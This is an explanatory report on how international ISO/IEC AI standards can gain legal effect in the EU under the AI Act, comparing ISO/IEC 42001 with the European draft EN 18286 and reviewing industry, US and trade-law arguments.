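# Adopting ISO/IEC AI standards as European standards under the EU AI Act

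## How an international AI standard can gain legal effect in the EU

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Providers of high-risk systems have heavy duties, such as managing risks, controlling data quality and enabling human oversight. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

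The Act sets the outcomes a provider must achieve. Technical standards, which are voluntary documents that experts write by consensus, supply the engineering detail. Many international AI standards already exist, but their legal effect under the Act depends on whether they are only adopted as European standards or also cited in the Official Journal of the European Union.

An international standard becomes a European standard (EN) when the European standards bodies adopt it. The European Commission can then cite the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. Only citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers unless an authority shows otherwise. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, Smith counts this among the most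 widely misunderstood points of EU product law. Smith writes that the European bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and that adoption alone would give those texts no special legal status.

Under the agreement that CENELEC (2016) signed with its international counterpart, an international standard is a recommendation that no country has to implement. Once it is adopted as a European standard (EN), however, national standards bodies across Europe must each publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Adoption does not determine whether an AI system complies with the AI Act.

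### The organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, writes standards for information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards, which carry both organisations' names, as in "ISO/IEC 42001".

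CEN is the European counterpart of ISO, and CENELEC is the counterpart of IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission. Part of the committee's job is to consider whether to adopt SC 42's standards. According to a 2026 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee had published 18 standards and was developing 35 more.

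In its early years, JTC 21 mostly adopted finished international documents. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by May 2025. Eight came from ISO/IEC, and the other three were technical reports, which set no requirements.

European national standards bodies vote in ISO and IEC and also in the European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC. The United States, China and Japan belong to ISO and IEC but have no vote in CEN or CENELEC.

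The Commission requests standards but does not write them. It funds some of the work and sends officials to JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors", who monitor whether the drafts fit the Act and raise quality problems early.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European bodies make at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The standardisation request therefore comes first. It is a formal order that lists the legal requirements the standards must cover. For AI, the European Commission issued its request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it with a deadline of April 2025. A second request followed in 2025, after the Act had become law, and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a working paper of the Council of the European Union. The Commission wants standards on ten subjects:

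- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management systems
- conformity assessment

Working groups in JTC 21 then draft the texts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a borrowed international text contains only "should" sentences, it has no requirement against which anyone could check a provider. Drafting has been slow. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was part of an exceptional package meant to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's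 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The draft then goes to enquiry. Under CEN-CENELEC's procedure for joint committees, national standards bodies consult interested parties in their countries, submit comments and vote on whether the draft is acceptable as a future European standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that any interested party in a member country may comment, including people who do not belong to the national body. The drafters work through the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

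Annex ZA, a table that maps the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law, is drafted alongside the main text. Consultants appointed by the Commission compare the draft and its annex with the legal requirements at several points before publication. Bisconti and Galisai want the mapping to be traceable clause by clause, since a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

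Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the Commission finds that the text reflects the law accurately, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. According to Smith, the wait is usually months or even years. It was shorter for EN 18286, a European standard on quality management systems written for the Act. National bodies finished voting on 11 June 2026, when CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still listed it as not harmonised. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

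### What the presumption does for a provider

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

A cited standard spares a company much of the work of arguing that its approach is adequate, because the company can point to a shared method that has already passed an official review. Without such a standard, Bisconti and Galisai write, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would receive evidence in a different form from each one.

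An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence. The presumption also applies only to the requirements that the citation covers, so a provider that fully follows EN 18286 gains a presumption about its quality management system but not about the accuracy of its AI system. The provider must still comply with the Act itself.

Providers do not have to use a cited standard. Smith notes that a provider may rely on any other document, including an uncited ISO/IEC standard or the company's own specification. The provider must then show in its documentation how that document meets the Act's requirements. International AI standards can therefore already serve as evidence under the Act, but they do not shift the burden of proof unless they are cited.

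### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid duplicating work. Under its principles, members commit to working primarily in ISO, and identical standards in both organisations are "the highest goal", according to CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). ISO recognises that CEN has particular needs, including harmonised standards, and the two may proceed separately if joint work does not give the expected results.

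One way for CEN to cooperate with ISO is to adopt a standard that ISO has already published. The European committee opens a project and the national bodies vote on the text at the enquiry stage. If they approve it, CEN skips the formal vote. CEN and ISO prefer identical adoption, which leaves the technical text unchanged. If Europe needs changes, CEN and ISO should first try to revise the standard together. If that fails, CEN may adopt a modified version, but it must explain the changes and give the version a different reference number.

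ISO and CEN can also develop a new standard in parallel. ISO leads unless a simple majority of the participating ISO members from outside CEN agrees that CEN should. The lead committee drafts the standard under its own rules. According to KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, the other committee may send up to four observers and comment through them. ISO and CEN then hold their ballots at the same time, with 12 weeks for the enquiry and eight for the final vote.

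Annex ZA links this joint process to EU law. The CEN committee supplies the annex, which stays in the shared draft during the votes but is published only in the CEN edition. If the Commission's consultants report a lack of compliance before the final vote, both ballots stop for up to 12 weeks while the two committees look for a remedy. They can revise the text, remove its link to EU law, split the project in two or abandon it. An objection based on EU law can therefore delay the international standard too, including for ISO members outside Europe.

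The Frankfurt Agreement serves the same purpose for IEC and CENELEC. They signed it on 14 October 2016 to replace the 1996 Dresden Agreement, which had replaced the 1991 Lugano Agreement. IEC again takes the technical lead, but parallel voting is automatic, whereas committees under the Vienna Agreement have to choose parallel work project by project. When IEC members vote on a draft standard, CENELEC members vote on the same text as a draft EN, unless CENELEC has exempted the committee concerned.

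If an IEC text does not fit the European regulatory framework, CENELEC may write "common modifications", which are additions, alterations or deletions that become part of the EN. CENELEC then offers them back to IEC. If IEC's members approve a draft but CENELEC's reject it, IEC still publishes it, and CENELEC's technical board decides what Europe will do.

CENELEC, which handles electrical standards, draws more on international standards than CEN does. About 80 percent of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC publications or derive from them, according to CEN-CENELEC, while ISO texts make up about 35 percent of CEN's portfolio.

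### How the agreements apply to SC 42

SC 42's standards belong to ISO and IEC jointly, so neither agreement fits them exactly. CEN and CENELEC handle this with rules for their joint committees. Under these rules, JTC 21 names either CEN or CENELEC as the lead organisation for each project. The project follows the lead's procedures and only the lead's members vote, but the finished standard bears both logos.

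The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC have also delegated to joint committees such as JTC 21 the decision whether to adopt a standard that ISO/IEC JTC 1 or one of its subcommittees has published, or to develop a new one in parallel. The committee's secretary opens an eight-week consultation, and the committee decides by simple majority, with one vote per country. This decision is required before any SC 42 standard enters the European system for the first time. In practice, JTC 21 often follows the Vienna pattern. ETUC reported that JTC 21's programme in mid-2025 included parallel projects, led by ISO, on a taxonomy of AI methods and on functional safety.

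Once an SC 42 standard is an EN, a revision of the original automatically starts a parallel European revision, unless the technical boards grant an exemption. The committee secretary has to confirm any links to legislation. This helps companies that sell worldwide, because the European and international texts stay aligned. For a cited standard, however, the Commission would have to reassess whether the new edition still matched the Act.

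### Three routes to legal effect

In the simplest route, JTC 21 adopts the ISO/IEC text unchanged as a European standard (EN), and the Commission then cites the EN. International texts are common among harmonised standards in other fields. By CEN and ISO's count, 28.5 percent of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation at the end of March 2026 were identical to ISO standards or derived from them. This is good evidence that an ISO origin does not prevent citation. It is weak evidence of how often the Commission cites unchanged texts, because the figure includes standards whether or not the Commission accepted them and combines identical texts with adapted ones.

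International text can also gain legal effect with European additions. The lightest is a table called Annex ZA, which the European Commission says will accompany the harmonised standards it cites under the AI Act. The annex doesn't change the technical clauses, so it helps only where those clauses already do what the law requires. Where they fall short, the European bodies have to change them. The rules allow an SC 42 standard to be adapted for the Act in this way, but CEN almost never modifies ISO texts. Modified ISO standards make up 0.17 percent of its portfolio.

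The remaining route is normative reference. A European standard can require the use of another document, and its Clause 2 lists every document it references this way. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, following the referenced document counts as a way to meet the requirement that refers to it. Smith explains that the document's legal effect comes entirely from the cited European standard and extends only as far as the reference does. An ISO/IEC standard could therefore support a presumption of conformity without being cited itself.

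Logging shows how an international standard and a European one might be paired. SC 42 has been writing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, while JTC 21 has been drafting prEN 18229-1, which supports the Act's Article 12 on record keeping. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European standard's annex links it to the Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026. How much of ISO/IEC 24970 gains legal effect will depend on whether the finished European standard requires its use or only mentions it.

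The draft of EN 18286 was deliberately written without normative references, and its comparisons with other standards are in informative annexes, which impose no requirements. Complying with an ISO/IEC standard that appears only in such an annex therefore does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Three SC 42 standards that are already European standards

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning" and describes basic concepts, including the life cycle of an AI system and the roles of the parties who build, supply and use it. It became a European standard (EN) in 2023, and by mid-2025 the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, was finishing an amendment to cover generative AI.

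ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing the risks of AI. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guidelines, for organisations that develop or use AI. Its provisions are recommendations, so an organisation cannot certify itself against them. It became a European standard (EN) in 2024.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, controls and reviews an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, and auditors can certify against it. According to the entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, JTC 21 sent the unchanged text to enquiry in November 2025. It became an EN in March 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists British, Dutch, Irish and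 Swedish editions. None of these editions carries a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had already ordered a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires.

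## The case for building on the international standards: industry groups and the United States

Several industry groups want Europe to use more of the existing international AI standards and write fewer of its own. The United States has complained about European standards in general since long before the AI Act.

These groups and governments may want JTC 21 to adopt SC 42's standards, and may also want the Commission to cite them. Or they may want only alignment, with JTC 21 keeping its own drafts compatible with SC 42's standards.

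### Why companies prefer international standards

A company that sells AI systems in Europe, the United States and Japan would rather run one risk management process than three. If the European standard differs from the international one, the company has to maintain two processes or apply the stricter rules everywhere. In *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024), the German digital industry association Bitkom therefore asks for harmonised standards that are as compatible as possible with ISO/IEC standards. More than four-fifths of its members are headquartered in Germany, and it worries mainly that European providers will face trade barriers when they sell abroad.

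The trade association DIGITALEUROPE adds in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) that European versions of global standards often need extra specifications. These take time to write, raise costs and put European companies out of step with global supply chains.

Companies could also reuse work they have already done. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already has documented policies, trained staff and audit records. If the standards for the AI Act contained the same requirements, much of this would count towards compliance. Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI Act Normen schaffen* (2025) makes a broader argument, based on existing practices rather than certificates. It points to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and to ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management. Medical device and machinery makers also have their own standards. Bitkom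 wants JTC 21 to write requirements that companies can meet within these frameworks.

This helps established companies most, since a start-up without a management system has to build one either way. It also depends on the international standard requiring roughly what the Act requires, and the European Commission says ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

Speed is another argument for adopting the international standards. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, noted in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time and that Europe could adopt work from ISO and IEC. Bitkom expected adoption to speed up the process significantly. It also pointed out that companies outside the standards committees cannot see the European drafts, so they have to develop their products without guidance. They can, however, buy a published ISO/IEC standard and start using it.

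Adoption would save drafting time, but it might not shorten the legal review that comes before citation. DIGITALEUROPE reports that, until mid-2022, only about 19 percent of the standards submitted to the Commission's consultants received a positive assessment. An international standard adopted unchanged would have to pass the same review, and it was not written with the AI Act in mind.

### What each industry group asked for

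In December 2024 Bitkom asked for the harmonisation process to give "clear priority to the adoption of existing ISO standards for AI". It probably expected citation to follow, since harmonised standards exist to support EU law, but it did not ask the Commission to cite any particular SC 42 standard.

In its May 2025 paper, Bitkom mainly asks for the European requirements to align with existing practice, naming ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. It goes further on conformity assessment, asking for the harmonised standard to rest entirely on documents from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Those are also international standards, but SC 42 does not write them. Bitkom also asks for 24 more months before the high-risk requirements apply, and for fewer standardisation projects.

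DIGITALEUROPE went furthest, arguing in its paper of 20 May 2025 that existing international standards can meet most regulatory needs, even in AI, and "should be fully adopted", though the paper does not mention SC 42 or ISO/IEC 42001. DIGITALEUROPE uses the term international standards for those of ISO, IEC and other bodies, such as the engineering association IEEE and the web standards body W3C.

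In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE complains about slow citation, saying that companies put time and money into standards because they expect the Commission to cite them. It does not demand that the Commission cite international AI standards, although its two complaints together come close to that. Its complaint about citation covers harmonised standards in every field, and it would admit the standards of international consortia only if they meet the essential requirements of EU law. By February 2026, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE was asking for a delay to the high-risk rules, partly because standards were missing.

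In its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, made none of the three demands. The paper gives eight recommendations for amending the Act and mentions standards only to welcome later deadlines because the standards are late.

The industry groups ask for adoption, alignment and more time, but none of these papers asks the Commission to cite an unchanged SC 42 standard under the AI Act.

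### What companies said about the burden

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They wanted to know how companies, especially start-ups and other small firms, were dealing with the standards planned for the Act.

*Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy website, identifies time as the main burden. It says most organisations could not realistically implement the standards in the time available, and smaller ones would find it hardest. The study expected most of the standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, and the high-risk rules were then due to apply from August 2026. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), the industry group EAIF cites earlier studies estimating that implementation takes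 12 months or more.

Interviews with 23 organisations can show what kinds of problems companies face and why, but they cannot establish how common those problems are among all providers of high-risk AI or give a reliable average cost. The study concentrated on leading companies, which may have more money and staff than a typical small provider. Its sponsors, the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute (the policy arm of a venture capital firm), both have an interest in lighter rules.

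The finding about time only partly supports the case for international standards. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would save time if the European standard matched it, but a company new to both would have to learn either one from the beginning.

### What the United States has asked for

The US government's complaint is older than the AI Act. In *Key Technical Barriers to American Exports* (2010), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused the Commission of promoting European regional standards to give European producers an advantage.

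USTR explains the complaint in *European Union*, a chapter of its yearly report on foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate. The edition cited here is an older one that uses trade figures for 2017. A US manufacturer that does not use a harmonised standard has to prove that its product meets EU law. USTR calls the cost and uncertainty of doing so "often prohibitive", even where an international standard is at least as strict as the European one. Manufacturers therefore feel compelled to use European standards. The committees that write those standards generally exclude people from outside the EU, and the few who take part cannot vote.

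The same reasoning would apply to a US company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 and finds that only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity. But USTR was writing about European standardisation in general, before the AI Act existed.

USTR also did not want Europe to rely only on ISO and IEC. It objected that the EU uses trade agreements to reserve the label "international standard" for a list of organisations, none of them based in the United States. USTR argues that a US-based body can also write international standards if it follows World Trade Organization (WTO) principles. By that reasoning, AI standards from the US-based IEEE could qualify as international standards just as SC 42's do.

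USTR has treated the AI Act itself differently from year to year in more recent editions of the National Trade Estimate. According to the TACD (2024), a forum of US and EU consumer organisations, USTR dropped the proposed Act from its list of digital trade barriers in 2024. NetChoice, a US technology trade association, says USTR added it to the 2025 edition as a new compliance burden. That is a complaint about the law as a whole, not a request that Europe use SC 42's standards. USTR (2026) submitted the next edition on 31 March 2026, with an announcement that mentions neither the EU nor AI.

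The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration also advises exporters on standards in general. Its *EU Country Commercial Guide* says that using harmonised standards is "often essential", although the law makes them voluntary. In a June 2026 fact sheet, the agency warns that foreign rules which depart from international standards can create problems for US exporters (International Trade Administration, 2026). It estimates that technical barriers potentially concerned 94.1 percent of US exports by value between 2016 and 2025. That figure counts every export that a measure might have affected, so it does not measure lost trade.

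In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) of 21 August, the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's car standards and to give EU-based and US-based standards organisations more chances to work together in "key sectors of mutual interest". The statement does not say whether AI is one of those sectors, and mentions AI only where it says the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips. The commitment to cooperation does not directly cover ISO and IEC, because they have their headquarters in Switzerland.

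The Commission has since resisted US pressure to change EU rules. During a dispute over a law on companies' supply chains, a spokesperson said that "neither our rules framework nor our regulatory autonomy are up for negotiation", according to CTV News' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*.

China raised the formal concern about the AI Act at the WTO. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, studied the concerns about digital products that countries had brought to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade by mid-2025. Of the 16 concerns about EU measures, China raised 14 and the United States raised two. China's first statement on the AI Act made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's, and the final law kept a broad definition. Lachmann concludes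 that the EU used the exchange to explain its rules and took little from it.

These US documents all support making it easier to sell products in Europe that follow standards from outside Europe, but none includes a request for the EU to adopt or cite SC 42's standards.

### Does trade law require the EU to use international standards?

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to keep product rules from becoming needless obstacles to trade. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that follows an international standard also gains some legal protection. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that WTO members then presume that its regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle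 to trade.

Applied to AI, the argument is that the EU should base its harmonised standards on SC 42's work. The AI Act is mandatory and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, and SC 42 has published international standards on the same subjects. The US think tank ITIF went further in *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), accusing the EU of wanting to ignore both international standard-setting and trade law. That was an exaggeration, since most of the documents JTC 21 had published by May 2025 came from ISO/IEC.

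Article 2.4 covers technical regulations, which are mandatory. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the agreement covers voluntary standards separately in Annex 3, a code of good practice. The code also requires standards bodies to start from international standards, but it allows exceptions, such as when a standard gives "an insufficient level of protection". Under Article 4.1, governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies follow the code, but they need only take reasonable measures to ensure that regional bodies such as CEN and CENELEC do.

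A critic could answer that harmonised standards are not voluntary in practice, because the Commission orders them, reviews them and gives them legal effect, and the alternatives can be expensive. According to Lachmann, the United States made a similar argument about a draft Chinese standard on vehicle cybersecurity, saying it would effectively become a requirement. But providers remain free under the AI Act to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead, if they do the extra work of proving that they comply.

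When China objected to an EU cybersecurity measure, the EU replied that the standard was voluntary and that companies without certification would suffer no significant consequences. The EU would find it harder to defend the second claim for a standard cited under the AI Act, because citation shifts the burden of proof.

The EU's better defence is probably the exception for inappropriate standards. The European Commission says that it prefers international standards and that Europe writes new ones where the international ones do not match the Act. If ISO/IEC 42001 serves a different purpose from the Act, the EU can call it inappropriate even under Article 2.4. The dispute would then depend on the content of each standard, and the EU would have a weaker case wherever an SC 42 standard met the Act's requirements.

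It is also unclear how well the agreement fits AI, because its rules cover trade in goods and many AI systems are software or online services. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the AI Act hard to judge under WTO agreements because their rules do not suit the technology. But Lachmann notes that governments have recently stopped arguing that digital products fall outside the agreement, and the EU did not make that argument when China raised the AI Act.

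Even a strong legal case would be hard to enforce. Only 11 of the 57 WTO disputes involving the agreement have led to findings under it. The WTO's appeals body no longer functions, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the matter unresolved. For now, trade law gives the United States an argument to use in negotiations with the EU, but little power to force a change.

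## The case for European standards where the international ones do not match the Act

The European Commission prefers international standards, but only where they match the AI Act. It explains this most fully in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, sent on 8 January 2025 to the group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Commission wrote that some international standards offer "interesting guidance" but do not seem suited to the Act's objectives. It gave the example of ISO/IEC 42001, which it said treats risk as a matter for the organisation, whereas the Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

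The same letter says that other international standards might fit, partly because European experts helped write them with EU law in mind. CEN and CENELEC can adopt those standards and submit them to the Commission, which will assess them for citation. The letter adds that the standardisation request has provisions on how international and European work should fit together.

The European Commission was firmer in a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and "ruled the international standard to be unsuitable". The Commission's reasons were that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

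That conclusion covers one standard and one article. The Commission gave it as guidance to the people drafting the European standards and did not rule out SC 42's other work.

### What the Act needs from a standard

The technical argument comes from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2024. The paper says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. Standards for the Act have to protect individuals from the AI system. These aims often overlap, since a system that injures people is usually bad for business, but a company can profit from a system that harms people.

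The JRC also wants standards to cover AI systems and products, from the first idea to monitoring after sale. A well-run organisation can still release a dangerous product. The JRC says the focus on products should "complement" the focus on organisations, so it still sees a use for management standards.

The JRC says that a standard must contain requirements, because guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity. But it warns that too many abstract requirements would burden companies without telling them what to do.

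How well the international work fits the Act depends on the subject. The JRC finds the largest gap in risk management, where ISO and IEC take "a very different approach". It says existing ISO/IEC work on data leaves out several things the Act needs, such as choosing data measures to suit the risks a system poses to people. It is more positive about transparency, where a planned ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation if it covers risks to individuals and society. Harmonised standards could also build on ISO/IEC robustness techniques, and some security controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family would apply to AI.

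The Commission uses similar criteria when it reviews standards. It has decided that its own staff will assess the AI standards, using a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC for outside consultants. Under the checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

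That last criterion fits Article 17 poorly, because the article regulates the company by requiring it to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went to enquiry, therefore has clauses on staff competence and resources. So dealing with organisations cannot disqualify ISO/IEC 42001 from supporting Article 17. The Commission's stronger objection is about the management system's purpose and whose risks it controls.

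Standards written in Europe can also fit the Act poorly. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards worked together.

### ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 22989 is mainly a vocabulary, so following it cannot show that an AI system is safe. It could still support the Act if its terms matched the legal ones, but the two define "AI system" differently. ISO/IEC 22989 describes an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Act describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives.

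Ordinary software that applies fixed rules could meet the ISO/IEC definition but fall outside the Act because it infers nothing. A company that used the ISO/IEC definition to decide which of its products the Act covers could therefore get the wrong answer.

To deal with this, the draft of EN 18286 takes "AI system", "provider", "deployer" and "intended purpose" from the Act, with small changes of wording. It takes "machine learning model", "training", "inference" and "prediction" from ISO/IEC 22989, and bases its diagram of the AI life cycle on the same standard. The international vocabulary works well for technical terms that the Act does not define.

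The problems with ISO/IEC 23894 are that it contains only guidance and that it uses the ISO 31000 definition of risk, which is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation. The draft of EN 18286 instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

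Rewriting each "should" in ISO/IEC 23894 as "shall" would turn its recommendations into requirements, but a company would still only have to manage risks to its own objectives, which may or may not include protecting the public. The European programme instead has a separate draft on risk management, prEN 18228, from which EN 18286 takes its definitions of risk and harm.

### ISO/IEC 42001 compared with EN 18286

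ISO/IEC 42001 is a stronger candidate because it contains requirements that auditors can check. An annex in the October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The table combines that annex with notes elsewhere in the draft. CEN and CENELEC may have changed the text before publishing the final standard.

| Draft EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
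|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and 4.3: legal requirements and scope | 4.2 and 4.3: interested parties and scope | The draft starts from the law that applies to the AI systems |
| 4.4: strategy for regulatory compliance | No matching clause | The provider must choose and document how it will meet each essential requirement |
| 5.1 and 5.2: management and quality policy | 5.1 and 5.2 | The draft modifies the ISO/IEC text to serve a regulatory purpose |
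| 6.2: quality objectives | 6.2 | Objectives must take legal requirements into account |
| 8: product realisation | 8: operation | The draft covers the design, testing and documentation of each AI system |
| 9.1 to 9.5: deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring and serious incidents | No matching clause | The draft includes duties and deadlines from the Act |
| 9.6: nonconformities | 10.2 | The draft adapts part of the ISO/IEC text and copies part of it unchanged |
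| 10: performance evaluation | 9 and 10 | A provider must also review its system if a serious incident exposes a weakness in it |

The annex overstates the gap in one place. It shows no counterpart for Clause 9, although a note in the draft says that 9.6 comes from ISO/IEC 42001. The annex also compares only the main clauses, so it omits ISO/IEC 42001's separate list of controls, which includes some on suppliers and on monitoring AI systems in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

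Standards with matching headings can also differ in purpose. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a tool that satisfies customers but breaks the Act's rules on data would be of poor quality.

Some of the added clauses are specific. A provider must report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider can plan and test certain changes in advance, and the draft describes how to document them. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might already have a process for handling incidents, but it would have to add the reporting deadlines and a way to contact the authorities.

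The draft separates two kinds of risk. Clause 6.1 covers risks to the working of the quality management system, such as a shortage of expertise. Clause 8.1 covers risks that the AI system poses to people, and a note warns against confusing the two. Much of what a company does under ISO/IEC 42001 would help with Clause 6.1, but the company would still have to do the work under Clause 8.1.

CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* expects most organisations to adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them, because two annexes match the draft to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. If the law firm is right, a separate European standard would cost certified companies less than the industry groups fear, though adapting their systems would still cost something.

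Annex ZA of the draft EN 18286 covers the subjects listed in Article 17(1), but for risk management it applies only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A provider could therefore follow every clause of EN 18286 and still need another standard, or its own evidence, to show that it manages risks to people properly.

### A hiring tool judged by its cost and by its harm

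An invented example shows why the definition of risk matters. A company builds an AI tool to screen applicants for its own vacancies, which makes it a provider under the Act. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 20 of the qualified applicants in group A (10 percent) and 60 of those in group B (30 percent).

The company has 50 vacancies and 320 qualified applicants left, so it can fill every post. It values each lost applicant at €100, or €8,000 for all 80. It also estimates a 2 percent chance of a discrimination claim costing €500,000, an expected cost of €10,000. Retraining the tool would cost €60,000, which is more than the total expected cost of €18,000 from leaving it alone, so by that measure the company should not retrain it.

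The tool has a serious fault when judged by harm to applicants. Qualified people in group B are three times as likely to lose their chance of a job, and bringing their error rate down to 10 percent would spare 40 of them. Under the draft of EN 18286, the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on factors such as how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether it falls on people who are disproportionately at risk. The €42,000 that the company saves by not retraining the tool does not affect severity under that definition.

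The two methods can lead to the same decision. If the chance of a claim were 20 percent, the expected cost would rise to €108,000 and the company would retrain the tool out of self-interest. But the chance of a claim depends on whether applicants find out about the error rates and sue. Rejected applicants seldom see such figures, though the harm to them is the same whether or not they find out.

The European draft sets no maximum acceptable gap. It requires test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable measures, but the provider chooses them. This tool, with a gap of 20 percentage points, would fail a limit of 5 points but pass a limit of 25. The provider would have to defend the higher limit under its risk management system, so the protection depends heavily on the standard for Article 9.

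The draft is also weak on consultation. In its example of a recruitment tool, consulting workers and their representatives is "essential", but under the clause itself the provider only "should consider" consulting interested parties.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that a company could complete every step in a standard on bias and the harm could remain. This is a fair criticism of any standard that regulates procedures without setting a minimum result, wherever it was written.

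### Could a company make ISO/IEC 42001 strict enough?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can point out that it requires an organisation to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. The company in the example would therefore have to look at the 60 rejected applicants. It could also adopt a rule that error rates must never differ by more than 5 points, whatever the repair costs.

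This is a good answer to the Commission's brief description of ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that the standard is concerned only with the organisation. It also shows that a careful company can use the standard as part of its work under the Act.

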